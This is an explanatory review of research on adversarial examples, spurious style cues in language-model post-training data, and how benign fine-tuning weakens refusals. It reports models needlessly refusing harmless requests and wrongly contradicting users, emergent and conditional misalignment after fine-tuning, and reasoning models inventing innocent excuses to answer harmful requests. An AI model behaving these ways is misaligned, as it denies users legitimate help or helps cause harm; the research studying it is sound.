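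Real networks show a similar loss of ordinary accuracy after adversarial training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and 86.5% for an adversarially trained one. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.8% and 82.9%. The protection is also limited. Crawford and colleagues found that attackers could still manipulate the predictive features of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by changing colour values by up to 32/255. The effect on accuracy depends on the amount of training data. When Tsipras and colleagues used only a few training examples, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, apparently because the altered inputs served as extra examples. The loss appeared as the training set grew.

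They also looked for the weak features in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas a robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

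No classifier can be both accurate and robust on the artificial dataset, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. Photographs may be different, since people seem to classify them both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, and that a network might rely on fragile features even where a robust and accurate solution exists. If the second point is right, accuracy and robustness may not have to conflict in real images, but we would still need to explain why networks miss the better solution.

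Weak features do not help on every input. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that robust models classify better than ordinary models do, and attributes this to non-robust features misleading the ordinary models. Some such images must exist whenever two imperfect classifiers make different errors. In the artificial dataset, the strong feature is right and the average of the weak features is wrong on about 13 of every 10,000 inputs.

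### When a robust solution exists and training misses it

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) studies the case where accuracy and robustness do not conflict. In its dataset, either robust or non-robust features are enough for near-perfect accuracy, so which kind the network learns depends only on how training proceeds.

Each input consists of patches, like a photograph cut into squares. Every class has a robust pattern u and a non-robust pattern v, and each patch contains either αu or βv, plus noise. Li and Li assume that α is much larger than β, and that β is about as large as the noise. Robust patches therefore stand out, like a cat's ears in a photograph, while non-robust patches look like random texture. They also assume that non-robust patches far outnumber robust ones. An attacker can change each patch enough to replace one class's v with another's,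 but not enough to hide u.

The learner is a small two-layer network whose response to a weak signal grows with the cube of that signal. Let A and B stand for how strongly it has learned u and v. Early in training, each step increases them by amounts proportional to

A² · Σα³ (summed over the robust patches) and B² · Σβ³ (summed over the non-robust patches)

In Li and Li's simulation, one patch had α = 2 and fifteen had β = 1, so the sums were 8 and 15. Because each step depends on the square of what the network has already learned, a small difference in speed soon grows large. If both values start at 0.01 and grow at these rates, A has only just doubled by the time B has grown a hundredfold. By then the network classifies its training examples correctly, so little error is left to learn from, and it never learns much of u.

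Li and Li proved that, when the patches have enough dimensions, ordinary training almost always ends this way, with near-perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and almost none under attack. An attacker can swap one class's faint pattern for another's without examining the network. Adversarial training begins the same way, but once the network relies on v, the training attacks cancel v and only u is left to learn from. In the simulation, accuracy under attack stayed at zero for about 150 of the 1,000 passes through the data, then began to rise.

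These assumptions are broadly plausible for photographs, since the parts that people recognise often fill only a small part of an image. The exact condition is much harder to meet, because it compares the cubes of the patches' strengths. If a robust patch is ten times as strong as a non-robust one, it counts as much as 1,000 of them, so the non-robust patches would have to outnumber the robust ones by far more than a thousand to one. The simulation avoided this problem by making the robust pattern only twice as strong. The theory also predicts near-perfect accuracy for the adversarially trained network, so it cannot explain why real networks lose accuracy when trained this way. Tsipras's model explains that loss, but assumes that no better solution exists.

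Li and Li tested their prediction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt images to carry either robust or non-robust features and tracked how well networks classified each kind during training. Ordinary training mostly improved accuracy on the non-robust images, while adversarial training strengthened robust learning and held back non-robust learning. These results agree with the theory, but the measurement is doubtful because Crawford found that images rebuilt to hold only robust features still contain non-robust ones. Li and Li want to extend the proof to deep networks and to attacks of more than one step.

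### More features than dimensions

Both theories treat features as separate quantities, but a network has to represent them with a limited set of internal values. A layer with 20 values has room for 20 features at right angles to one another, meaning that the network can change one without affecting its reading of the rest. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, with each direction scaled to length 1, then reading feature j gives

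a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i

The sum is the interference from the other features. It is usually small because most features are absent from any given input. An attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly, so that their effects on the target add up. If 200 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 1 to the target's reading, although each change contributes only 0.005. On this account, a feature may be fragile because the network stored it in a direction that overlaps with other features, even if the pattern it responds to is clear.

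Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 values and then tried to reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying the share of features present in the inputs. When features were rarer, networks stored more of them, and an attack that changed the input by a tenth of the input's usual size did more damage to the reconstruction. The only exception was when networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which made the networks temporarily less vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the pair of networks they compared, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

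They also examined ResNet18, a common image classifier, in versions trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which split its internal activity into many separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. When they compared ordinary images with adversarial examples, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, but a simpler attack hardly changed it. They suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, and that the relabelled-image experiment worked because the altered images contained interfering combinations of useful features. They did not test this second suggestion, and they could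 not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness would change too.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate the best attack in advance. Each input contains some amount of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most. That answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, so they could confirm that an attack fooled the network without changing the correct class. The network had to pass the evidence through fewer internal values than there were classes. Attacks found by the usual search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many internal values as classes, 1,000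 attempts produced no successful attack.

The training data also affected how often attacks transferred between networks. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and an attack made for one fooled another only 5% of the time. When the researchers made the evidence for neighbouring classes tend to appear together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Superposition thus offers a separate explanation of why adversarial examples transfer, in which correlations in the data lead networks to arrange their features similarly.

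Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the decision. They measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted which other classes an attack would also push up or down. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Width of the last layer | Ordinary accuracy | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with the attack's effects |
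|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The narrowest networks are poor classifiers, but networks of another design showed the same trend in overlap while their accuracy varied less. The effect also appeared when the layer was not deliberately narrowed. With stronger weight decay, a routine setting that keeps a network's weights small, a network with 384 values in that layer used about 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

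These results explain the form of an attack better than why it succeeds. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat while the correlation changed. If overlap in the last layer were the main weakness, widening that layer should have helped. Interference in earlier layers might still be responsible, but the experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

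Other evidence conflicts with the idea that robust networks need less superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many features networks effectively used before and after adversarial training. The number rose on two-class tasks, sometimes doubling, but fell by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. Like Gorton and Lewis, Bereska and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, but the two groups' measures differed, and Shi and colleagues warn that neither is a direct count. They conclude that overlapping features cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody has established how much they matter in ordinary deep networks.

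Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account to the older one. In the same toy network with 100 features and 20 values, Elimadi made 30 features strong to represent robust features and 70 faint to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four settings tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them. Superposition would then fall simply because the network has fewer features to store. But the design made the loss of the faint features likely. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the faint ones, and the attack's total size was several times the maximum strength of any faint feature. Elimadi also chose settings at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

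### Fragile parts of robust features

A non-robust feature that responds to a cat's whiskers is entangled with the robust features of the cat. To test whether networks learn such entangled features, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* trained networks on images relabelled to make the networks rely on non-robust features, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, a network trained on one kind should do no better than chance on the other.

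On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random wrong labels scored 21% to 23%. Networks trained with fixed wrong labels, which should push the score below chance, still scored 11% to 14%. Scores on nine-class ImageNet were higher, at 22% to 24% with fixed labels, but chance is 11% only if all nine classes are equally common, and dogs dominated the 2019 version. The clearest evidence is therefore the rather small effect on CIFAR-10.

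The rebuilt test images may also have kept some non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues' rebuilt training images did. That would also be a form of entanglement, according to their explanation of why such features survive. Someone inspecting a dataset would have no reason to flag whiskers as a problem.

### What an auditor could learn from the data alone

The weakness in Tsipras's dataset is fully present in the data, but it is hard to find by checking one feature at a time. Each weak feature has a correlation of about 0.03 with the label, and in a sample of 1,000 examples, unrelated features often show correlations that large by chance. With 10,000 examples, 0.03 is three times the typical chance correlation, but about 27 of every 10,000 unrelated features would still show a correlation at least that strong. An auditor would do better to train a simple classifier on all the features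 at once and attack it. The weak features really are correlated with the label, so an auditor who found them would still have to decide whether to remove them.

The other accounts also require knowledge of the network. Li and Li's two training methods produce opposite outcomes from the same examples. In Stevinson's task, a wider layer eliminates the successful attacks without any change to the data. The bugs that Nakkiran and Crawford studied differ even between copies of one network trained on the same images, so examining those images could not predict them. Interference is more predictable. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, the pattern of overlap between classes was very similar across random starting points, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, so an auditor who trained one network of the intended design could learn something about the next.

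What a language model learns from its training data also depends on the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers in 27.7% of judged cases after fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning but blocked one group of directions in the model's internal activity, the rate fell to zero. Blocking a random group of the same size left it at 27.5%. The training examples were the same each time, so reading them could not have revealed the difference.

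Reading the training text may still reveal some of the danger. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Minegishi and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure computer code. Removing the half of the examples whose internal features were closest to toxic features cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing examples at random, but only about as well as having a language model read the examples and choose which to remove.

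## How do ordinary post-training data teach a language model unintended cues?

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each made to teach one behaviour and each with its own style. In the mix, the style of a request helps predict which behaviour should follow, so a model can learn to respond to the style instead of the meaning. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training, after the chunks of data that developers combine. They traced several failures to particular datasets used to train Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its training data.

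### How style comes to predict behaviour

To build the mixture, according to the developers' report, *Tulu 3* (2024), they first chose target skills such as mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. They built a separate mixture for each skill, keeping whichever gave the best score on that skill and ignoring the other scores. Then they combined the mixtures and adjusted them until the overall results were good. The final 939,344 examples include conversations with real users, chats written by volunteers, older language-processing tasks in fixed templates, and mathematics problems that GPT-4o invented and solved.

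A dataset of refusals teaches a model to refuse sometimes but rarely shows where refusing should stop, so the model has to infer the boundary from whatever distinguishes those examples from the rest of the training mixture. Murray and colleagues see this as a difference from classic shortcut learning, because people agree on which photographs show a cow but haven't specified exactly when an assistant should contradict a user.

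Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, give a causal account of how a task and a style become tied together. The people who create a dataset decide what task it teaches and, often without meaning to, what voice or slant its examples share. If every example has both, nothing in the dataset tells the model which of the two it should learn. They write the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x as a sum over the personas p that it might adopt:

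P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

Training on examples that all share one persona makes a model more likely to adopt that persona, even for prompts on subjects the dataset never covers. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit gave more right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics.

The analysis also suggests why a model may learn a style more strongly than the task. A consistent style pushes the model's internal numbers in the same direction in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many directions. Suppose 1,000 examples cover 100 subtasks equally, and each example adds one unit to the style's direction and one unit to its own subtask's direction. The style's direction accumulates 1,000 units, while each subtask's direction accumulates only 10. The proof also assumes that the pretrained model assigned low probability to the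 style, since training changes little where a model already predicts well.

A habit learned from data in a single style can spread to all kinds of prompts. Mixing in data in another style gives the model a way to tell the two apart, so it can learn to show the habit only when a prompt resembles the examples that taught it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Training on insecure code alone makes the model give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. With the mixtures, even at 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, the rate was 22.3% after training on only 20% insecure code.

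Shaib and colleagues tested a similar mechanism under controlled conditions. They wrote 21,606 training examples in which each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, had its own sentence pattern. The wording showed only that two things were related, so the pattern was the only sign of the type of fact. After fine-tuning, three sizes of OLMo 2 completed 92% to 94% of the facts in their usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% in a pattern taken from another type of fact.

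Shaib and colleagues' evidence from real post-training data is weaker. On a sentiment task it had been trained on, OLMo 2 answered 85% of prompts reworded with synonyms correctly when the template was familiar and 48% when it was unfamiliar. They could not observe which templates were familiar, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. Some of the gap comes from this way of sorting the templates.

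### SURF: searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such habits without knowing the cues in advance. It needs no access to a model's internal activity or training data, so it also works on commercial models.

To use SURF, someone first writes a rubric that describes a misplaced behaviour and when it would be appropriate. One rubric covers telling users they are wrong when they are right. SURF also needs a pool of prompt attributes, short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". The researchers had a language model extract these from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.

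In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes at a time and has a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. It typically produces 360 prompts this way and sends them to the model under test. Another language model judges each response against the rubric and scores it from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 should be a failure that a user would plainly find unwarranted. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and uses them to decide which attributes to draw next. The weight of attribute a is

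w(a) = Σ s_j, summed over the saved prompts j that used attribute a

where s_j is the score of prompt j. If two saved prompts with scores of 90 and 80 both asked for a yes-or-no answer, that attribute gets a weight of 170. An attribute that appears in only one saved prompt, with a score of 60, gets 60, so SURF will draw it about a third as often. Over several rounds, the search concentrates on combinations that set off the behaviour. Separate runs settle on different combinations, so the researchers usually ran fifteen in parallel.

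They searched for five kinds of misplaced behaviour in Tülu 3 and in six commercial models from late 2025. The table gives the percentage of 75 final outputs that violated each rubric.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
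| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages describe the 75 worst outputs that SURF found among tens of thousands of attempts, from fifteen runs of several rounds each with 360 prompts a round. They don't measure failure rates in normal use. A score of 100 for refusals means that SURF could fill its list with needless refusals, but an ordinary user might rarely see one.

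The individual failures are easier to interpret. In each of these examples, the model gave a response that would suit some other request. When a user told Claude Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking a son in his room while the boy's friend cried, the model treated the message as a riddle and answered that the "stubborn boy" was a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help write a routine web function, apparently because its name and description contained words like "voucher" and "invoice". GPT-5.1 turned a few everyday conditions, such as going for a walk if it is sunny, into a Python program.

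Comparisons between models need some caution. The attributes came from Tülu 3's data, so the search could miss cues specific to another developer's data. Claude Opus 4.5 also served as a judge, at least for wrongful contradictions, and had the lowest score in that column. It may contradict users less often, or it may be lenient towards reasoning like its own. The low scores for mathematics could mean that the models rarely use it where it doesn't belong or, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, that the search was less effective there.

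### TURF: tracing a failure to its data

The developers of the commercial models have not released their training data, so outsiders cannot check where these habits came from. For Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues used a companion tool called TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), which starts from a bad response and searches the fine-tuning data for similar behaviour.

TURF first has a language model describe every training prompt with ten attributes and every response with ten more. It then converts each attribute into a list of numbers, so that attributes with similar meanings have similar numbers. Finally, it groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute.

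Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model replies with a long program. TURF first has a language model list ten attributes of the reply. This model is not given the rubric, so that it doesn't merely write that the reply broke the instructions. A second model, which is given the rubric, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often the corresponding prompts fall into each cluster. Finally, it checks which attributes of the user's prompt fall into the most common clusters. Here, "mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits, "mentions Python" had 312, and "is in Korean" had 3, so TURF identified the programming concept as the likely trigger.

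The count measures how often a cue accompanies the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs when the cue is present. It also doesn't correct for attributes that are common throughout the dataset. A high count is a good reason to examine part of the data, but only further tests can establish that those examples caused the failure.

### What the Tülu 3 data taught

Tülu 3 showed a real version of the formal-language problem described earlier. It sometimes wrote code when language questions used elaborate vocabulary. TURF attributed 831 of its 1,000 hits to formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one programming dataset, Evol CodeAlpaca. That dataset makes up only 11% of the mixture, so the word is strong evidence that an example comes from it. Someone reading the programming data alone would hardly notice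 the word, because at most about 1.6% of the examples contain it.

Tülu 3 learned who made it from a much smaller set of examples. Of roughly 940,000 training prompts, Murray and colleagues count 220 about the model's identity. These appear to come from 24 fixed prompts with handwritten answers, each repeated ten times. After training, Tülu 3 sometimes attributed other companies' models, including Claude, to the Allen Institute. The developers had filtered out responses with information about models or their makers, as well as examples containing keywords such as "OpenAI". This filtering probably removed many examples that could have taught the model that other companies also make assistants.

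In another case, the cue was LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The NuminaMath-TIR dataset makes up 6.8% of the mixture. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets. In addition, 65% of its responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it invents SymPy's output when it imitates these responses. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to problems from a separate mathematics dataset, without changing the questions, Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%. Its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

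Formatting also affected how much the model reasoned before answering. Some of Tülu 3's training examples present a passage under a heading like "Context:" and teach the model to extract information from it and reply with only yes or no. The researchers reformatted 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tests, to look like these examples, but didn't ask for a short answer. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often only a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different post-training, answered both versions with nearly the same length and accuracy, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

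Some failures came from individual examples that a careful reader could have flagged, rather than from a pattern spread across examples. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search turned up several training examples with responses that refused to give technical details of that phone. The model also answered some simple questions with unwanted short stories, about 8% of the time for the prompts tested. The data contained many such stories, including one in reply to a parent who wanted to encourage a child to read. By contrast, a reader would have no reason to flag a programming question just because it contains "elucidate".

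### Removing and balancing examples

Adding LaTeX to a problem shows that the model responds to LaTeX, but not that a particular dataset taught it to. To show that, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model. Murray and colleagues did this for two behaviors.

CoCoNot is a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach a model when not to go along with a request, such as when a question has a false premise. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something that person did not invent. For example, if asked when James Watt invented the airplane, the model should reply that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The training answers were all correct, but they made the form of the question a sign that its premise was false.

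The researchers trained models with different numbers of these false inventions and different numbers of true ones, to which the model should give a normal answer. The models denied fewer true inventions when trained on fewer false examples or more true ones. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so correcting the balance largely preserved the behaviour the developers wanted. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced the denials of true inventions, so examples about other subjects had contributed to the habit.

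The developers' own tests would probably not have revealed this. *Tulu 3* reports that when they removed the safety datasets, which include CoCoNot, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 while most other scores stayed about the same. They concluded that the safety data were largely independent of the rest. But their benchmarks measured skills such as mathematics and programming, and a model can do well on those while giving the wrong answer about Franklin.

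The other retraining experiment examined a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often added to the end of its solutions to two-part math problems. More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and when a problem has parts numbered 1 and 2, the phrase follows 93% of the time. Models trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as its source. When the researchers varied how many two-part examples had the phrase and how many did not, the models' use of it rose and fell accordingly.

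These experiments are good evidence that the examples caused the two habits. The evidence for the other cases is less direct. For LaTeX and the extraction format, the researchers changed the prompts but did not retrain the model, and for formal vocabulary they mainly report a strong association in the data.

### In what sense the cues are brittle

An incidental cue fails when a prompt's style doesn't match the task that style usually accompanies, as when a person uses formal words to ask about language. A small change to the prompt may not correct the response. Rewording the prompts that SURF found lowered the failure rate only slightly, and in most searches the average stayed in the tens of percent. A paraphrase usually keeps properties such as the subject, format and general tone, so it may also keep the cue.

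Adding a cue can be much easier than removing one. Adding a few LaTeX symbols to a mathematics problem can change how Tülu 3 tries to solve it, even though the problem itself is the same. In this respect, the behaviour is fragile in much the same way as an image classifier's response to a faint pattern.

Claude Haiku 4.5's denial of correct sums shows how irregular the boundary can be. Murray and colleagues asked it 60 versions of the question whether 2+5=7, twenty times each. It answered "no" every time to 33 of them and never to 16. It always denied the sum when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" (For one version, "Is 2+5≠7?", "no" is the right answer.) The researchers describe the failure as very robust but found no clear pattern in the wording. The failure also depended on the numbers. Haiku rejected most small sums but tended to accept those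 in which the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other.

Shaib and colleagues' results also suggest a limit to how much the wording can change before a cue usually fails. Their models completed at least 90% of the facts when opposites replaced key words in the usual sentence pattern, but only 13% to 24% when random words filled the same grammatical pattern. The nonsense question about Paris that still produced the answer "France" was therefore not typical.

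Surrounding text weakens the habits too. When Murray and colleagues put earlier questions and answers before an invention question, Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions, even if the earlier answers were denials. This is possibly because it had learned the habit from short, isolated questions. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own apps, greatly reduced the failures that SURF found in Claude models. The main results come from single prompts without such instructions, so they probably overstate how often people using those apps would encounter the failures.

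### What later training changes

After fine-tuning, Tülu 3 went through direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Murray and colleagues measured several habits after each stage by adding each habit's cue to a set of prompts and recording how much the responses changed. The habits included giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian than in English, and leaving out any introduction when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not remove them. The model still invented SymPy results even after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards only correct answers.

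The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all trained on the same fine-tuning data, and all three learned the habits, though the smallest showed them most consistently.

How much the training method matters may depend on the task. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, a study from Scale Labs, compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-based methods on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading cue. Models often, but not always, performed worse when more examples contained the cue. The preference-based methods could hold up relatively well in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

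Murray and colleagues traced failures only to supervised fine-tuning data, and their retraining experiments did not include the full reinforcement learning stages. Their work therefore shows that behaviors learned in fine-tuning can survive reinforcement learning, but provides little evidence about behaviors that reinforcement learning creates. They also studied only single exchanges, and longer conversations could produce other failures.

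OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had favoured answers with creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

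OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning data, which can pass a habit on to the next model. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its programming assistant, Codex, to suppress the habit.

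## Can harmless fine-tuning data weaken a model's refusals?

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can have more serious side effects than a habit of mentioning goblins. A model that used to refuse harmful requests can start to answer them. Developers who only want to adapt a model to their own work can cause this by accident, even if none of their training examples is harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first reported the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, which are widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Only LLaVA-Instruct involves images as well as text. The models went through each collection once. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and GPT-4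 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored 5.

| Model and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning consistently weakened safety more in areas such as malware, fraud and political campaigning than in others, possibly because the models' original safety training had covered those subjects less thoroughly. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes for the overall effect but tested neither. A model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to refuse.

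### Measurements on newer models

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They made most of these with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Three of their five datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and the programming collection Code-Alpaca, contain varied instructions. GSM8K contains only school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains only medical exam questions.

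Refusals counted as weakened if a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. Among the LoRA versions of the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. The instruction datasets raised compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% in Qwen3 32B. Compliance varied by as much as 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a dataset's effect can vary even on a single model.

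The single-task datasets mostly left refusals intact, although GSM8K raised compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial damage from LoRA training on GSM8K in two models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. Fine-tuning on mathematics data therefore does not reliably preserve refusals.

Fine-tuning on a very small amount of harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a developer would probably notice. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 5,000 examples raised the unsafe share less, to 44.8%, but the damage was easier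 to miss because the MMLU score fell only to 65.3%.

Training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers may have a larger effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open reasoning models with the models they were built from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The reasoning models, which had been trained further on subjects such as mathematics and programming, did so for between 60% and 95%. Their reasoning often included an unfounded innocent explanation for the request, such as that a user asking how to steal card details from a shop was a security professional testing its defences. The training data for one family of these models, about 1,000 examples, contained none of the phrases that typically introduced such explanations, such as "maybe the user". The threshold for a harmful answer was low, at 2 on a scale from 1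 to 5. The study also compared finished models instead of controlled training runs, so the harmless data may not account for the whole difference.

### Does a fixed format outweigh refusal?

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unleashing the Unseen* that a strong but harmless feature of the training data, such as a fixed response format, can outweigh a model's learned tendency to refuse. They took the idea from Ilyas and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples exploit real features. In one experiment, they fine-tuned five models on harmless answers written as numbered points, harmless answers written as poems, or a random sample of ordinary answers.

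None of the models complied with harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on numbered points, they complied with 72.7% to 99.7% of them. After training on poems, the rate was at most 14.2%, and for Llama 2 it was lower than the 20.2% reached after training on ordinary answers. A uniform style is therefore not enough to override refusals. Numbered points may be worse because harmful instructions naturally come as a series of steps.

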